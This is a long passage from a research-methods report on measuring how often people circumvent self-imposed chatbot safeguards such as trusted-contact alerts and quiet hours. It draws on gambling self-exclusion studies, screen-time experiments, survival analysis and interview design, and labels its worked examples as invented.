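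In Ontario, the people who dropped out had, on average, less severe gambling problems before their exclusion than those who stayed. Those who answered at least one of the two later surveys had averaged 10.5 on a scale of gambling problems where 8 or more counts as severe, compared with 7.9 for those who answered neither. But the two groups had similar scores during the exclusion itself, so a researcher could not confidently say which group would have breached more.

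A Swiss study shows how quickly a cohort can become too small. Lischer, Schwarz and colleagues surveyed 346 casino gamblers for *Gambling Behavior of Excluded Gamblers in a Multi-venue Exclusion System* (2023), and 87 of them were barred at the start. They hoped to have 80 barred gamblers in the third survey, a year later. Of the 242 people who completed all three surveys, only 33 had been barred throughout.

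Ten of those 33 (30%) had used unlicensed gambling sites in the months before the last survey. Because the sample is so small, the true figure could be anywhere from about 17% to 47% through chance alone. The sample may also have included people whom a casino had barred against their wishes, and their gambling elsewhere would not count as circumvention as defined here.

The effect of attrition depends on what the people who dropped out did. Suppose 500 people enrol in a cohort and 250 are still taking part after a year, of whom 50 (20%) have circumvented their safeguard. If the 250 who dropped out circumvented theirs at twice that rate, that adds another 100 people, and the true figure is 150 out of 500, or 30%.

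| Rate among the 250 who left (invented numbers) | Total who circumvented | True rate among the 500 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50 | 10% |
| Half the rate of those who stayed (10%) | 75 | 15% |
| The same rate (20%) | 100 | 20% |
| Twice the rate (40%) | 150 | 30% |
| Everyone | 300 | 60% |

Researchers can narrow this range with what they learned at enrolment. Suppose 200 of the 500 had been in crisis during the year before they joined. Only 70 of them stay, and 28 of those 70 circumvent the safeguard (40%). Of the other 300, 180 stay and 22 circumvent it (about 12%). Applying each rate to its whole original group gives about 80 and 37 people, or 23% of the 500.

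This correction raises the estimate from 20% to 23%, but not to 30%. It assumes that within each group, people who left behaved like those who stayed. If people tended to leave because they had circumvented the safeguard and did not want to discuss it, adjusting for facts recorded at enrolment could not fully correct for that.

It would be better to lose less information in the first place. At enrolment, participants could allow OpenAI to keep reporting whether their contact was still in place, even if they stopped answering questions. The researchers could also phone a random sample of those who stopped responding. Both would have to stop for anyone who withdrew from the study, but not for someone who only forgot to reply.

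### Time to first circumvention

Time-to-event analysis measures how long each person goes from when the safeguard takes effect until they first circumvent it, or until the study ends if they never do. A yearly rate loses this timing because it counts someone who circumvents a safeguard on the second night the same as someone who does so in the eleventh month. If most first circumventions came in the first week, people might be testing the feature or regretting how they set it up. If most came within an hour of a warning, the warning itself would deserve attention. Since many people will have no crisis, it would also be useful to measure time starting from each person's first crisis.

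Some people can no longer circumvent the safeguard because something else happens first. Ben, for example, decided after careful thought to remove his contact. Someone else might give up chatbots altogether, which may be a sign of recovery. Statisticians call these competing outcomes, and they are common in gambling. During the Swiss study, 63% of the barred gamblers had at least one exclusion lifted. Among gamblers who used the Monzo block, 36% lifted it at least once.

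The standard Kaplan–Meier method works well for people whose follow-up simply ends, because it assumes that their later risk matches that of people still under observation. That assumption makes no sense for Ben, who no longer has a safeguard to circumvent. *Modelling competing risks in nephrology research* explains that applying the method to competing outcomes gives the probability for an imaginary world without those outcomes.

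An invented example shows the size of the error. Of 100 people, 10 circumvent their safeguard in the first six months. At the end of that period, 40 others drop the safeguard or stop using AI. Of the 50 who remain, 10 circumvent it in the next six months. So 20 of the original 100, or 20%, circumvent it during the year.

The Kaplan–Meier method multiplies the shares who avoided circumvention in each period: 90 out of 100, then 40 out of 50.

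0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72

It estimates that 28% circumvented the safeguard because it assumes the 40 who left would have behaved like the 50 who stayed. *Pitfalls and perils of survival analysis under incorrect assumptions* recommends calculating the cumulative incidence instead, which adds up the share of the original group who circumvented the safeguard in each period. Here that is 10% plus 10%, or 20%.

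Only half of the other 80% still had the safeguard, so we can't assume it protected all of them. A good report would give all the outcomes: 20% circumvented the safeguard, 40% dropped it or quit AI, and 40% kept it and never circumvented it. It would also separate dropping the safeguard from quitting AI, since a person who drops the alert may still talk to a chatbot every night.

Researchers can classify a removal made during a crisis only after the follow-up questions, but if it proves to be circumvention, they should date it to the day of the removal. They should also check whether someone who seems to have quit AI has moved to an untracked phone. A study of people at risk of suicide must plan to record deaths as a separate outcome, rather than counting them as people who stopped replying.

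### Estimating the cases that nobody found

Capture–recapture estimates how many cases two incomplete sources both missed. Ecologists developed it to count animals. For example, they mark and release some fish, then check what share of a later catch is marked.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that device records identify 60 people who circumvented a safeguard and a questionnaire identifies 50, with 30 people in both groups. The questionnaire therefore found half of the people whom the device records had found. If it also found half of everyone who circumvented the safeguard, its 50 people are half of the total:

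60 × 50 ÷ 30 = 100

The two sources together identified 80 different people, and an estimated 20 more appear in neither, for a total of 100. From chance alone, the total could be anywhere from about 85 to 115.

The method assumes that appearing in one source does not make a person more or less likely to appear in the other. That is doubtful here, because someone who uses a friend's phone to avoid the meter may also deny it in the questionnaire. Suppose the true total is 140. The device records identify 60 people, half of whom also admit to circumvention in the questionnaire. Of the other 80, only a quarter admit to it, which is 20 people. The questionnaire again identifies 50 people, 30 of whom are also in the device records, so the formula again gives 100. These counts alone cannot show whether the true total is 100 or 140.

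False cases raise the estimate instead. If 15 of the 60 people in the device records were like Chloe, who uses a second chatbot for work, they would never report circumvention in the questionnaire. Removing them lowers the estimate to 45 × 50 ÷ 30 = 75. But researchers may only be able to identify these people by asking why they used the other chatbot, and then the device records are no longer independent of what people choose to admit.

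Researchers also have to match people correctly between the two sources and use the same period for both. A third source, such as donated histories, would let them test some of the assumptions, but it would not help with people who avoid all three. The most secretive users are probably the hardest to find by any method, so the estimate is likely a minimum, provided the researchers have removed the false cases.

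### Consent, danger and the effect of being watched

People would join the cohort while well and agree to let researchers collect data about them when they are unwell. This is much like setting up the safeguard itself, and some will regret it in the same way. Participants should be able to pause the tracking at any time without giving a reason, even though researchers will lose data from some of the nights they most want to study. The monthly questions could include a reminder of what the study collects and an easy way to stop.

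The study would also affect people who never agreed to it. A meter on a family laptop can record a partner's conversations, and a donated history may contain a friend's secrets. Collecting less reduces the harm. Iannelli and Ai kept the times and lengths of messages but not their text. *Bowling with ChatGPT* did not collect the file with users' names and contact details, stored the rest on secure servers, and promised to delete it within three years of the project's end.

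Without the text, the researchers could not tell a suicidal conversation from one about a recipe. If they do collect text and read it as it arrives, they may learn that a participant is in danger. They would then need trained staff on call at all hours, and they would need to tell participants from the start when they would break confidentiality and whom they would contact. The trusted contact is the obvious person to call, but Grace moved to another app to keep hers from being alerted. If the researchers called that person, she might leave the study, and others who heard about it might never join.

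Researchers who read the histories months later are less likely to find an emergency in progress, but they are still responsible for responding, since the person may still be at risk. One workable compromise is to collect only times and app names during the year, ask about current safety in each monthly questionnaire, and have a clinician promptly call anyone whose answers are worrying. Researchers would need to tell participants plainly that nobody is watching their conversations, since some might otherwise rely on the study to send help.

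Tracking can also change what people do. *Exposed* (2025), a study of online privacy that used metered browsing, treats its figures as conservative because people who know about the meter may hold back. *When survey science met web tracking* instead cites preliminary evidence that people may not change their behaviour when observed, but notes that no experiment had yet tested this. Even if tracking doesn't change ordinary browsing, it may change how people behave in conversations they are already trying to hide.

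Researchers could test this by randomly assigning some of the cohort to full tracking and the rest to no tracking, then giving both groups the same questionnaire at the end of the year. If 12% of the tracked group and 20% of the untracked group reported circumvention (invented figures), the tracking probably either discouraged people from doing it or made them less willing to admit it. Researchers couldn't use device records to tell which, because the untracked group would have none.

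## Experiments with limits people set on their own use

A cohort study can show what people did after they set up a safeguard, but not what they would have done without one. People who want a safeguard differ from people who don't, so comparing the two groups can mislead. In an experiment, researchers offer the safeguard to people chosen at random, which makes the groups with and without the offer alike on average. The experiments closest to the AI case concern phone use and gambling.

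### A phone limit with a snooze button

For *Digital Addiction* (2021), the economists Allcott, Gentzkow and Song recruited about 2,000 American adults with Android phones in the spring of 2020. All the participants installed an app that recorded their screen time. The study focused on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers.

A randomly chosen 60% of participants also got a feature for setting daily limits on any app. A change to a limit took effect the next day, so nobody could raise one on impulse. When the time allowed ran out, the phone closed the app. Most participants could then "snooze" the limit to get more minutes, in some cases only after a wait.

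Limits were optional, but 89% of the group set at least one that was tight enough to have restricted their earlier use. In the last weeks of the study, 78% still had such limits. About 4% opted out permanently. An AI company should expect take-up well below 89%, because the surveys guided participants through setting limits that matched the amount of use they had called ideal. In a later policy brief, *Digital addiction* (2026), the same economists note that most major devices already offer limits and that people rarely use them.

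If participants had kept to every limit, their use would have fallen by about 53 minutes a day. Their time on the six targets fell by 22 minutes, or 16%, compared with the group that had no limits. Allcott and colleagues attribute the gap mainly to snoozing. These figures don't show that people circumvented more than half of their limits, because the 53 minutes covers limits on all apps and the 22 minutes covers only the six targets. Some snoozes, like some presses of Claude's "continue" button, are also not circumvention.

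Participants moved about 12 of the 22 minutes to other apps, where they had been less likely to set limits. By their own estimates, they also spent about four more minutes a day on the six targets on other devices, although that result was borderline. Total screen time may have fallen by only about six minutes. That could still be a success for someone who wanted less Facebook and now listens to podcasts, but it is a poor result for someone who wanted to use their phone less.

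The economists also paid a random quarter of participants to use the six targets less for three weeks. These people cut their use by 56 minutes a day, with no detectable shift to other apps, and reported using the six targets less on other devices too. Allcott and colleagues do not explain this contrast. It suggests that displacement depends on people's motives as well as on how easily they can switch, so a figure from phone limits may not apply to a crisis alert.

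### Strictness and take-up

The limits built into most phones are much weaker, since users can dismiss them at once, but they evidently still have some effect. In a smaller experiment published in 2021, Hoong encouraged people to adopt the iPhone's app limits. Eddington, Poulsen and colleagues (2026), in *Student programming behavior with and without phone notification suppression*, cite her study as evidence that such limits can reduce time in the limited apps.

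Stricter tools tend to work better for the people who keep using them. GoalKeeper, a research app, locked people out of their phones for longer and longer periods once they exceeded a time goal. *SwitchTube* (Lukoff, Rao and colleagues, 2023) cites the GoalKeeper study among its evidence that stronger enforcement generally cuts screen time more, but warns that it can frustrate people into abandoning the tool. Users of another research tool, HabitLab, tended to start with difficult interventions and drift towards easier ones, while still hoping to return to the difficult ones. A log of overrides would not record that drift, which looks more like circumvention than a change of mind if people still wanted the stricter setting.

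Strictness can also put people off before they start. The figures in this table are invented.

| Wait before the safeguard can be switched off | Accept the offer | Of those, circumvent it | Share of everyone offered it who accept and never circumvent it |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 60% | 20% |
| Ten minutes | 45% | 40% | 27% |
| One week | 20% | 10% | 18% |

The one-week version has by far the lowest circumvention rate but fully protects the fewest people, so a company that judged the three versions by circumvention alone would pick the wrong one.

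A short wait may be a good compromise. The app One Sec makes people pause before another app opens and lets them abandon the attempt. *Before You Scroll Again* (Ahmed, Enkmann and colleagues, 2026) describes a field experiment in which 280 people using One Sec opened the targeted apps 57% less often over six weeks. Allcott and colleagues suggest that a wait helps if temptation fades quickly, because a person deciding whether to use an app in a few minutes is less tempted than one who can open it immediately.

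Their 2020 experiment can test this because it randomly assigned participants a snooze delay of 0, 2, 5 or 20 minutes, or no option to snooze. As of June 2026, the comparison between delays was still forthcoming. It should show how waiting affects the use of phone limits. But a manic episode can last for weeks, so a delay that outlasts the urge to check Instagram may do little for someone who is manic.

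Users may also want flexibility. Lukoff and colleagues recruited 46 Americans who were trying or planning to change how they used YouTube. Participants used three versions of an app for watching YouTube videos, each for a week. One version opened with recommendations, one opened with a search box and hid recommendations by default, and the third let people switch between the two. Participants reported more control and satisfaction with the third version and said it fitted their goals better. They liked being able to search for something first and explore afterwards, so they often intended to leave the restricted mode.

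We can learn little about take-up from this experiment because the researchers assigned the versions, and its main tests compared ratings rather than time spent or displacement. But the survey from which they recruited shows why counting overrides can mislead. Of the 817 goals that 606 YouTube users gave, 37% were to spend less time and about half concerned the kind of videos they watched. Similarly, someone who sets quiet hours in a chatbot may want to avoid one kind of conversation at night and not mind the others.

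Other experiments give mixed results on whether choosing a limit helps. ScienceAlert reports a 2026 study in which phone use fell further among people who chose their own limits. In *Digital Strategies for Screen Time Reduction*, Zimmermann and Sobolev found that self-set time limits reduced screen time less, and more gradually, than turning the screen grey. Techno Sapiens' *Are screen time limits backfiring?* describes experiments in which people who set limits on short tasks spent more time on them, unless the limits were very low. Perhaps people treat a generous limit as an allowance to use up, in which case a limit can fail even when nobody overrides it.

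### Two gambling trials

In November 2024, the Behavioural Insights Team ran a trial with 9,701 Danske Bank customers in the UK who had recently lost more than £150 to gambling within about a month. The team randomly assigned each customer to receive one of two messages about the bank's gambling block and spending limit, or no message. About 64% of recipients opened their message, but they had to contact bank staff to set up either tool, and hardly anyone did.

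In the headline figures, 1.1% and 0.8% of customers in the two message groups set a tool, compared with 1.0% in the group without a message. These figures seem to include 37 people who already had a limit before the trial. The report counts only 57 new tools, and the percentages imply that about 26 and 16 of these were in the message groups and 15 in the other. Even with the more successful message, only about one extra customer in 300 set a new tool, and that difference could be due to chance.

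Gambling deposits fell by 1.2% in one message group and 3.0% in the other, relative to customers who received no message. These differences could also be due to chance.

The Behavioural Insights Team had no data on whether customers got round the tools. The trial measured only deposits from accounts at one bank, and according to the report, 40% of online gamblers use more than one bank account. A customer who blocked this card and gambled just as much with another would have looked like a success. Randomisation would have made this less of a problem if the trial had measured all of the customers' gambling, because anything they moved elsewhere would still have counted.

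Take-up of voluntary limits is often low in gambling. *Gambling Harm-Minimisation Tools and Their Impact on Gambling Behaviour* (Riley, Oakes and Lawn, 2024) describes an Australian study in which 0.71% of online bettors who received a message set a deposit limit, compared with 0.08% of those who received no message. In another study it reviews, prompts led more people to set limits but did not reduce their gambling.

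Caillon and colleagues avoided the take-up problem by having participants set up the safeguard during an interview. For *Effectiveness of At-Risk Gamblers' Temporary Self-Exclusion from Internet Gambling Sites* (2019), they randomly assigned 30 French online gamblers to a seven-day self-exclusion that the gamblers could not shorten, and 30 others to gamble as usual. According to the trial's protocol, *Online gambling's moderators*, the exclusion applied only to sites the participant chose. Participants said they had not gambled on other websites during the week, and none extended the exclusion afterwards.

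The two groups did not clearly differ in money wagered or time spent gambling after 15 days or two months. After two months, the excluded group had improved more on measures of craving, illusion of control and feeling unable to stop. Those results barely passed the usual threshold for statistical significance, and the researchers had tested many outcomes.

The trial is weak evidence that a week's exclusion fails. With 30 people in each group, it could reliably detect only a large difference, of about three quarters of a standard deviation or more. The researchers also measured gambling over each person's last seven days of play, skipping days without gambling, so someone who played half as often but bet the same amount each time would have appeared unchanged. Most participants had never felt they had a gambling problem, and the researchers chose the exclusion for them, so the result may not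 apply to people who want to be barred.

### What random assignment can measure

Suppose a company randomly offers a safeguard to 1,000 users and not to another 1,000. The numbers here are invented. Over the next year, 270 people (27%) in the first group use a chatbot harmfully, compared with 300 (30%) in the second. Of the 1,000 people offered the safeguard, 400 accept, and 200 of those never circumvent it.

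| Effect | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Per person offered the safeguard | 30 fewer cases ÷ 1,000 | 3 percentage points |
| Per person who accepted | 30 ÷ 400 | 7.5 points |
| Per person fully protected | 30 ÷ 200 | 15 points |

Researchers can calculate the first figure without information about circumvention. If half of the people who accept the safeguard secretly move to another app, the 27% already includes any harmful use there, provided that the researchers measure it. The trial measures the net result but not the circumvention rate, because the same 3 points could come from a strong safeguard that many people circumvent or a weak one that few circumvent.

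To get the second figure, researchers also need to know how many people accepted, which the company can count. They have to assume that the offer doesn't affect the 600 who declined, and that nobody in the other group gets the safeguard. In the phone experiment, dividing the 22-minute reduction by the 89% who set binding limits gives a reduction of about 25 minutes per person who set them.

The bank trial shows that this division can give badly wrong results when take-up is low. The first message reduced deposits by an estimated £13 per customer over 11 weeks and led to about 11 extra tools among some 3,200 people. If those tools accounted for the whole reduction, each one would have prevented about £3,800 of deposits, more than three times what the average customer deposited in that time. The £13 reduction may be due to chance, or the message may have influenced people who never set a tool.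 The Behavioural Insights Team more sensibly estimated the effect per person who read the message, and could not distinguish that from zero either.

The third figure, 15 points, again raises the problem of counting hidden circumvention. It also rests on the assumption, probably false, that a safeguard does nothing for someone who circumvents it. Grace, the invented user who moved to a rival's app, might have kept her alert through three bad nights and moved only on the fourth. She counts as someone who circumvented the alert, even though it may have helped her on the first three nights. But the rival's app may handle suicidal conversations worse than ChatGPT does, in which case the alert drove her to a more dangerous app.

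The next table divides the same 30 prevented cases in different ways. It is also invented.

| Effect on the 200 people who circumvented the safeguard | Cases prevented among them | Cases prevented among the 200 who never did | Effect per fully protected person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowers harmful use by 5 points | 10 | 20 | 10 points |
| None | 0 | 30 | 15 points |
| Raises harmful use by 5 points | −10 | 40 | 20 points |

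With these numbers, the two effects always add up to 15 points, and the trial cannot show how to divide them.

Comparing the 200 fully protected people with the whole group that had no offer would not solve this. Many of the 200 may never have had a crisis, so they would have done better than average anyway. The group without the offer contains similar people, but nobody can identify them.

In the 2026 study of programming students, Eddington and colleagues randomly asked 22 students to silence phone notifications during about half of eight assignments. Students could ignore the request or stop at any time, so comparing them by when their notifications were actually off can easily lose the benefit of randomisation. While their notifications were off, students took breaks of five minutes or more about 19% less often. Fourteen students took fewer breaks and eight saw no improvement.

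But the analysis seems to sort the work by whether notifications were actually off, not by whether the researchers had asked for that. It has 201 observations, while 22 students doing eight assignments each would give at most 176 if each assignment counted once. It also treats a locked phone as silenced. Students may leave their phones locked because they are already concentrating, which may account for some of the 19%. The researchers acknowledge that motivation could have affected the result.

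Comparing the assignments by whether students had been asked would have avoided this problem, but it would have measured the effect of asking, which is probably smaller. The study doesn't report how often students ignored the request, and keystroke records could not show whether they used another device for distraction.

Even a well-analysed trial needs many people. With 1,000 in each group, the 3-point effect in the example has a margin of error of about 4 points, so the true effect could easily be zero. Dividing by take-up increases both the estimate and its margin, to 7.5 points plus or minus about 10. Reliably detecting a true difference of 3 points would take about 3,500 people per group.

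### A trial for chatbots

Quiet hours would be a good safeguard to test first, because a delay in switching them off is unlikely to put anyone in danger. A company could recruit adults who say, during the day and while well, that they want to stop talking to a chatbot late at night. Chance would put each of them in one of four groups:

- no offer for three months, then quiet hours with any delay they like;
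- quiet hours that they can switch off immediately;
- quiet hours that they can switch off after ten minutes;
- quiet hours that they can switch off only from the next morning.

The researchers should tell people which delay they would have before they accept, and should follow everyone, including those who decline. Otherwise the strictest version would look best simply because only the most determined people had chosen it. Guided set-up, as in the phone experiment, would probably lead more people to accept.

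This design measures the combined effect of take-up and overriding. To isolate the effect of the delay on overriding, researchers could run a second, smaller trial in which people agree in advance to accept any of the delays and are then randomly assigned one. About 290 people per version would be enough to detect a drop from 30% to 20% in the share who circumvent quiet hours.

The researchers could count how often people switched quiet hours off from the company's logs, but the main outcome should be late-night use, on any chatbot, that the person later regretted. They would have to measure it the same way in every group, using the questionnaires and records already described for cohorts. If they used only the company's logs, the strictest version might appear to work only because it led the most people to switch to other apps.

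### Ethical limits on testing in a crisis

Delaying the removal of a trusted contact is much riskier than delaying the end of quiet hours. A user may need to remove a contact who has become violent, and a random delay could mean that the contact receives an alert about them. Any trial of such a delay would need to let users remove a contact immediately if they say the contact is unsafe, without asking for proof. Some people would use this option just to skip the delay, which would make the data less tidy, but without it, users could stay linked to someone they are trying to escape. Researchers could count these immediate removals separately.

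Researchers should ask for consent and assign the delay while participants are well. They should not provoke or prolong a crisis to see whether the safeguard holds. Crisis services must remain available to everyone, and an independent board should be able to stop the trial if one group suffers more harm than the others.

OpenAI already offers Trusted Contact to adults, so withholding it from people who want it would be hard to justify. Researchers could instead randomise who sees a guided invitation first, leaving everyone else free to enrol through the settings. But this would make any effect harder to detect. In an invented example, the invitation raises enrolment from 2% to 12%, and enrolling lowers each extra person's risk of harmful use by 7.5 percentage points. The two groups' rates of harmful use would then differ by only 0.75 points, and detecting that would take nearly 60,000 people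 per group. A large AI company could invite that many, but few outside researchers could.

Rules that protect participants can also exclude the people the safeguard is meant to help. Caillon and colleagues excluded gamblers who were in treatment, were in debt or had a history of psychosis. Their caution is understandable, but a chatbot trial with similar rules could not show whether an instruction protocol helps someone with psychosis. A better trial would recruit people with past crises while they are well, keep clinicians on call, and involve people with similar experiences in its design. The Behavioural Insights Team sought this kind of input on a small scale when it asked 15 people who gambled or had experienced gambling harm to comment on its draft messages.

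Even then, few participants would have a crisis during the trial. If 20% of enrolled users had one in a year, as in the first invented example, researchers would need about 1,450 users per version to observe 290 people in crisis. They would also have to check that the delay had not changed who had a crisis, because if it had, the groups would not be comparable.

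## Interviews and first-person accounts

A trial could show that fewer people override quiet hours when they have to wait ten minutes, but not what people think while they wait. To learn that, researchers have to ask them or read what they have written. The most relevant written accounts come from Reddit, where people describe deleting a chatbot and coming back to it. The most informative interviews are with people who barred themselves from gambling.

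### Deleting a chatbot and coming back

Deleting an app is a crude way for people to limit their own use, and they can undo it in a minute. In *Understanding Teen Overreliance on AI Companion Chatbots Through Self-Reported Reddit Narratives*, Namvarpour, Brofsky and colleagues (2026) analysed 318 posts from Character.AI's Reddit forum by people who seemed to be aged 13 to 17. They searched posts from January 2023 to April 2025 for words such as "addict", "unhealthy" and "quit", used a language model to pick out those by teenagers, and removed irrelevant ones by hand. One researcher then coded the posts for six signs of behavioural addiction and reviewed the decisions with the team. Relapse, meaning quitting for a while and then returning, appeared in 15 posts (4.7%).

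One teenager had deleted the app countless times and always reinstalled it when feeling low. If that is typical, the limit fails mainly when users feel low, which is when it was meant to help. Another six posts (1.9%) mentioned trying similar sites, but the researchers link these to frustration with changes to Character.AI, so they are not evidence that people switch apps to escape their own limits.

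For *The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction*, Shen, Huang and colleagues (2026) searched 14 Reddit forums, added popular comments, and kept 334 entries in which people described their own addictive use. The three coders' agreement score rose from 0.69 to 0.78, where 1 is perfect, once they excluded general discussion of the subject. Of the 197 entries that mentioned symptoms, 45 (23%) mentioned relapse.

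People often tried to break the habit by deleting the app or their account. Thirteen entries called breaking the habit helpful and 15 did not. One user had repeatedly deleted their ChatGPT account and chats and still could not stop. Another, who was trying to stay away, dreamed about using a chatbot and woke up thinking their streak was over, so they presumably still wanted the limit.

Character.AI's design may have made quitting harder. When people tried to delete an account, a message warned that they would lose "the love that we shared". Anyone who then decided to keep the account would look like an ordinary active user in the company's records.

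People immersed in role-play had more success with replacements. In 18 of 19 such entries, they said that taking up a hobby or another outlet, such as drawing or writing their own stories, had helped. They too had taken the activity elsewhere, but they were happy with the replacement. Interviewers should therefore ask where people went when they say they "went somewhere else".

### Why posts cannot give a rate

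Relapse appears in 4.7% of the teenagers' posts. Shen and colleagues found it in 13% of all the entries they collected and in 23% of the entries with symptoms. None of these figures measures the share of people who return to a chatbot after deleting it. The two teams also counted different things, since Shen and colleagues defined relapse as being unable to cut down voluntarily, which could include people who had never deleted anything.

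Researchers can't calculate a relapse rate from Reddit posts because they don't know how many people deleted a chatbot, or how many of them returned while still wanting to stay away. Someone who deletes Character.AI and forgets about it has little reason to post about quitting, while someone on a fifth attempt may want advice. People who relapsed recently may also write posts that don't mention it. Both teams excluded deleted posts, which may have removed some of the people who felt most ashamed.

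People often write Reddit posts soon after the event, under a pseudonym and without a researcher prompting them, so Reddit is a good place to look for ways around safeguards that nobody thought to include in a questionnaire. In *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other*, Namvarpour, Chang and Razi (2026) analysed quotations from 3,930 posts that seemed to be by teenagers. One user copied old conversations into another account to carry on with the same characters. Another built their own version of a chatbot platform because they could not bear to wait for access to return.

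These users were reacting to lost histories and outages, not circumventing their own limits. But someone could get round a safeguard in the same ways, and few researchers would have thought to ask about a home-made chatbot. A third user said they could recreate a character on another service, but it would not feel like the same companion. Such attachment may keep some people from switching apps, although it would have made little difference to Grace, the invented user who only wanted to talk without triggering an alert.

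### Accounts from people in crisis

Ajmani, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Seeking Late Night Life Lines*, asked 53 American adults to write about a time when they turned to AI in a mental health crisis. They asked why people turned to AI, what else they had considered, and whether it helped. People turned to AI because they could not reach a professional or feared burdening others. The researchers collected the accounts in May and June 2025, about a year before Trusted Contact existed, so none can be about circumventing it.

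In some accounts, people change their wording or their app to get round a company's limits, but none describes someone in a crisis getting round a safeguard they had set up themselves. In the entries that Shen and colleagues collected, one user had spent a lot of time learning to get past ChatGPT's moderation, and another had left Character.AI for a chatbot without filters. Both wanted sexual content, and neither described a crisis. The interviewees who reworded prompts in the studies that Pendse and colleagues discuss are closer to that case, but they had not set the limits either.

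The fear of burdening others may also keep some people from setting up a safeguard at all. BetStop, Australia's self-exclusion register, lets people name a support person, much as ChatGPT lets them name a contact. In interviews with ACMA's researchers, some registrants said that shame or a wish not to worry anyone made it hard to ask someone. One had considered his wife but thought she already had enough to deal with. If chatbot users feel the same way, many of the people who most want to hide a crisis will never enrol, and the circumvention rate will not include them.

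### People who got round BetStop and were still glad of it

ACMA's researchers interviewed 30 current and former registrants, 15 before the survey described earlier and 15 after it. For the later interviews they sought people with particular experiences, and 11 of the 15 had started or increased other kinds of gambling while on the register. This was a sensible way to learn about displacement, but the interviews therefore can't show how common it is. The report gives no counts, only words such as "some", which it defines as about a third.

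Some interviewees rated the register as less effective because they were still gambling in person, on illegal or offshore sites, or through a loophole such as a relative's account. Most of them nevertheless felt better off overall, because the register had blocked the kind of gambling that did them most harm and the alternatives took more effort. One man still placed a bet at the pub every couple of weeks, but said online gambling had been almost too easy.

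A man the report calls Drew had lost a large sum and become homeless. He still gambles occasionally, but for much less money and with longer breaks, and he described BetStop as perfect.

These interviewees may be more positive about the register than registrants in general. Most were still on it, and the researchers acknowledge that volunteers were probably more open and confident talking about gambling. People the register failed badly may not have wanted to discuss it.

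The interviewees also valued how hard it was to leave the register. A few had tried to cancel early but gave up when they found they would have to speak to a doctor or counsellor. All of them were glad to be on the register when interviewed. Another registrant said that they would already have left if leaving were easy, and that gambling again would be the worst thing in the world for them. This suggests that many of the failed cancellations in BetStop's survey were lapses that the register prevented, though the few people who succeeded in cancelling might give a different account.

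One former registrant received an email from BetStop warning that their self-exclusion was about to end, waited for the day, and went straight back to the betting sites. They said they would not have known it was over without the reminder. BetStop also emailed support people about upcoming expiries, and for a few interviewees this led to conversations about whether to renew. An AI company that plans to ask users from time to time whether they still want their contact should consider that the question could prompt some to drop the safeguard and others to discuss whether to keep it.

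### Wanting it "right now" and regretting it later

In July 2024, seven people who had used illegal gambling sites while barred through GAMSTOP, Britain's online self-exclusion scheme, took part in two discussion groups for the Gambling Commission. Members of the Commission's advisory panel, who have experienced gambling harm themselves, led the discussions. Already knowing the leaders from support groups helped put the participants at ease.

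They described acting on impulse. One man said he was looking for "someone who would take my money right now". Few thought at the time about whether a site had a licence. Afterwards, according to the Gambling Commission, they were highly critical of the sites and called them predatory. Some had received emails advertising sites as outside GAMSTOP, and phone calls that continued after they changed their numbers.

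A woman called Harriet in the report had two months left on her ban when she went looking for somewhere to play slots. Her daughter had helped her register, and her sister had temporarily taken over her bank accounts. Harriet now feels the sites take advantage of people who bar themselves. Her anger suggests that she still values the ban, which would make this circumvention, but an interviewer would need to ask her directly, because she might be angry about the marketing and still think the ban had been her daughter's idea.

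These groups met after the Commission's first survey. Eleven members of the advisory panel had helped shape that survey in March 2024, a few weeks before 1,007 online gamblers answered it. They read the draft questionnaire in advance and discussed it for 90 minutes. Partly on their advice, the researchers chose "unlicensed" over "illegal". The researchers also rejected "unregulated", because it could describe a private bet between friends. A similar check could help a chatbot survey, since someone may not think of a feature that texts their sister as a "safeguard".

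### Telling a lapse from a change of mind

The BetStop interviews show a difference between two people whose records would look much the same. Cameron, another pseudonym, joined after a big win led him to gamble more often. He let his registration expire because he felt back in control and was confident he would return if he felt at risk again. This was a considered decision, so it counts as a change of mind. The person who received the reminder email also let a registration expire, resumed gambling the same day, and regretted what happened, but there was no longer a bar to circumvent.

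People may also set up a safeguard in a bad state and undo it calmly. Many of ACMA's interviewees said they joined the register during a brief "window of opportunity" when they felt ready to act. One had known about it for six months and signed up on the spot after losing a lot of money, furious with himself. Some of those who joined quickly or while upset had not taken in the details. If such a person leaves after a month of calm thought, leaving may be the more considered decision.

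A self-binding directive is a safeguard people set up against their own later decisions. It instructs clinicians to overrule the writer's refusal of treatment during a future severe episode of illness. In *Reasons for endorsing or rejecting self-binding directives in bipolar disorder* (*The Lancet Psychiatry*, 2021), Gergel and colleagues analysed written answers from 565 people who said they had bipolar disorder. About 82% supported the idea, most of them because their thinking becomes distorted when they are unwell. About 12% rejected it, and the rest were ambivalent.

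Those who rejected directives gave practical objections, raised human rights concerns, or argued that their thinking when unwell was still valid. The last argument is a problem for classifying circumvention by what people say after the crisis. Someone who regards their unwell judgement as their own might say that removing a contact during an episode was a real decision, even if they later restored it.

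Researchers could deal with this by asking people at enrolment: "If you switched this off during a crisis, would you want us to treat that as your decision?" Most people with bipolar disorder would probably say no, judging by Gergel and colleagues' results. But supporting a directive in principle is easier than having clinicians enforce one, so researchers should ask again after a crisis. If the two answers conflict, researchers should report the case as unclear.

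### An interview protocol

The Commission recruited its peer-led groups through support networks for safety reasons, but this left out people who had never sought help. For Trusted Contact, OpenAI could invite a random sample of everyone who had ever enrolled. Independent researchers would then choose a mix of people who had removed the contact, fallen silent, or kept the safeguard through a crisis. Crisis services and clinics could help reach others. The invitation should have a neutral subject line in case somebody else reads the user's email.

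Thirty interviews would reveal the common ways people circumvent a safeguard but could easily miss rare ones. If one in 20 circumventers uses a particular method, 30 interviews with randomly chosen circumventers have a 79% chance of including at least one person who uses it. For a method that one in 100 uses, the chance is 26%. Researchers should keep interviewing until several interviews in a row reveal nothing new, and include an "other" box in the survey that follows.

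When deciding how soon to interview people, researchers have to balance accurate recall against participants' safety. The Gambling Commission required participants in its peer-led groups to have used an illegal site at least 12 months earlier, to reduce the risk of distress, but acknowledges that the delay may have made their memories less accurate. A year is a long time to remember what one wanted on a particular night during a manic episode or a suicidal crisis. It might be better to invite people to write a few private notes once they feel steady, and to interview them one to three months later if they and a clinician agree that it is safe. A short second conversation after six months would show whether their view of the safeguard had changed.

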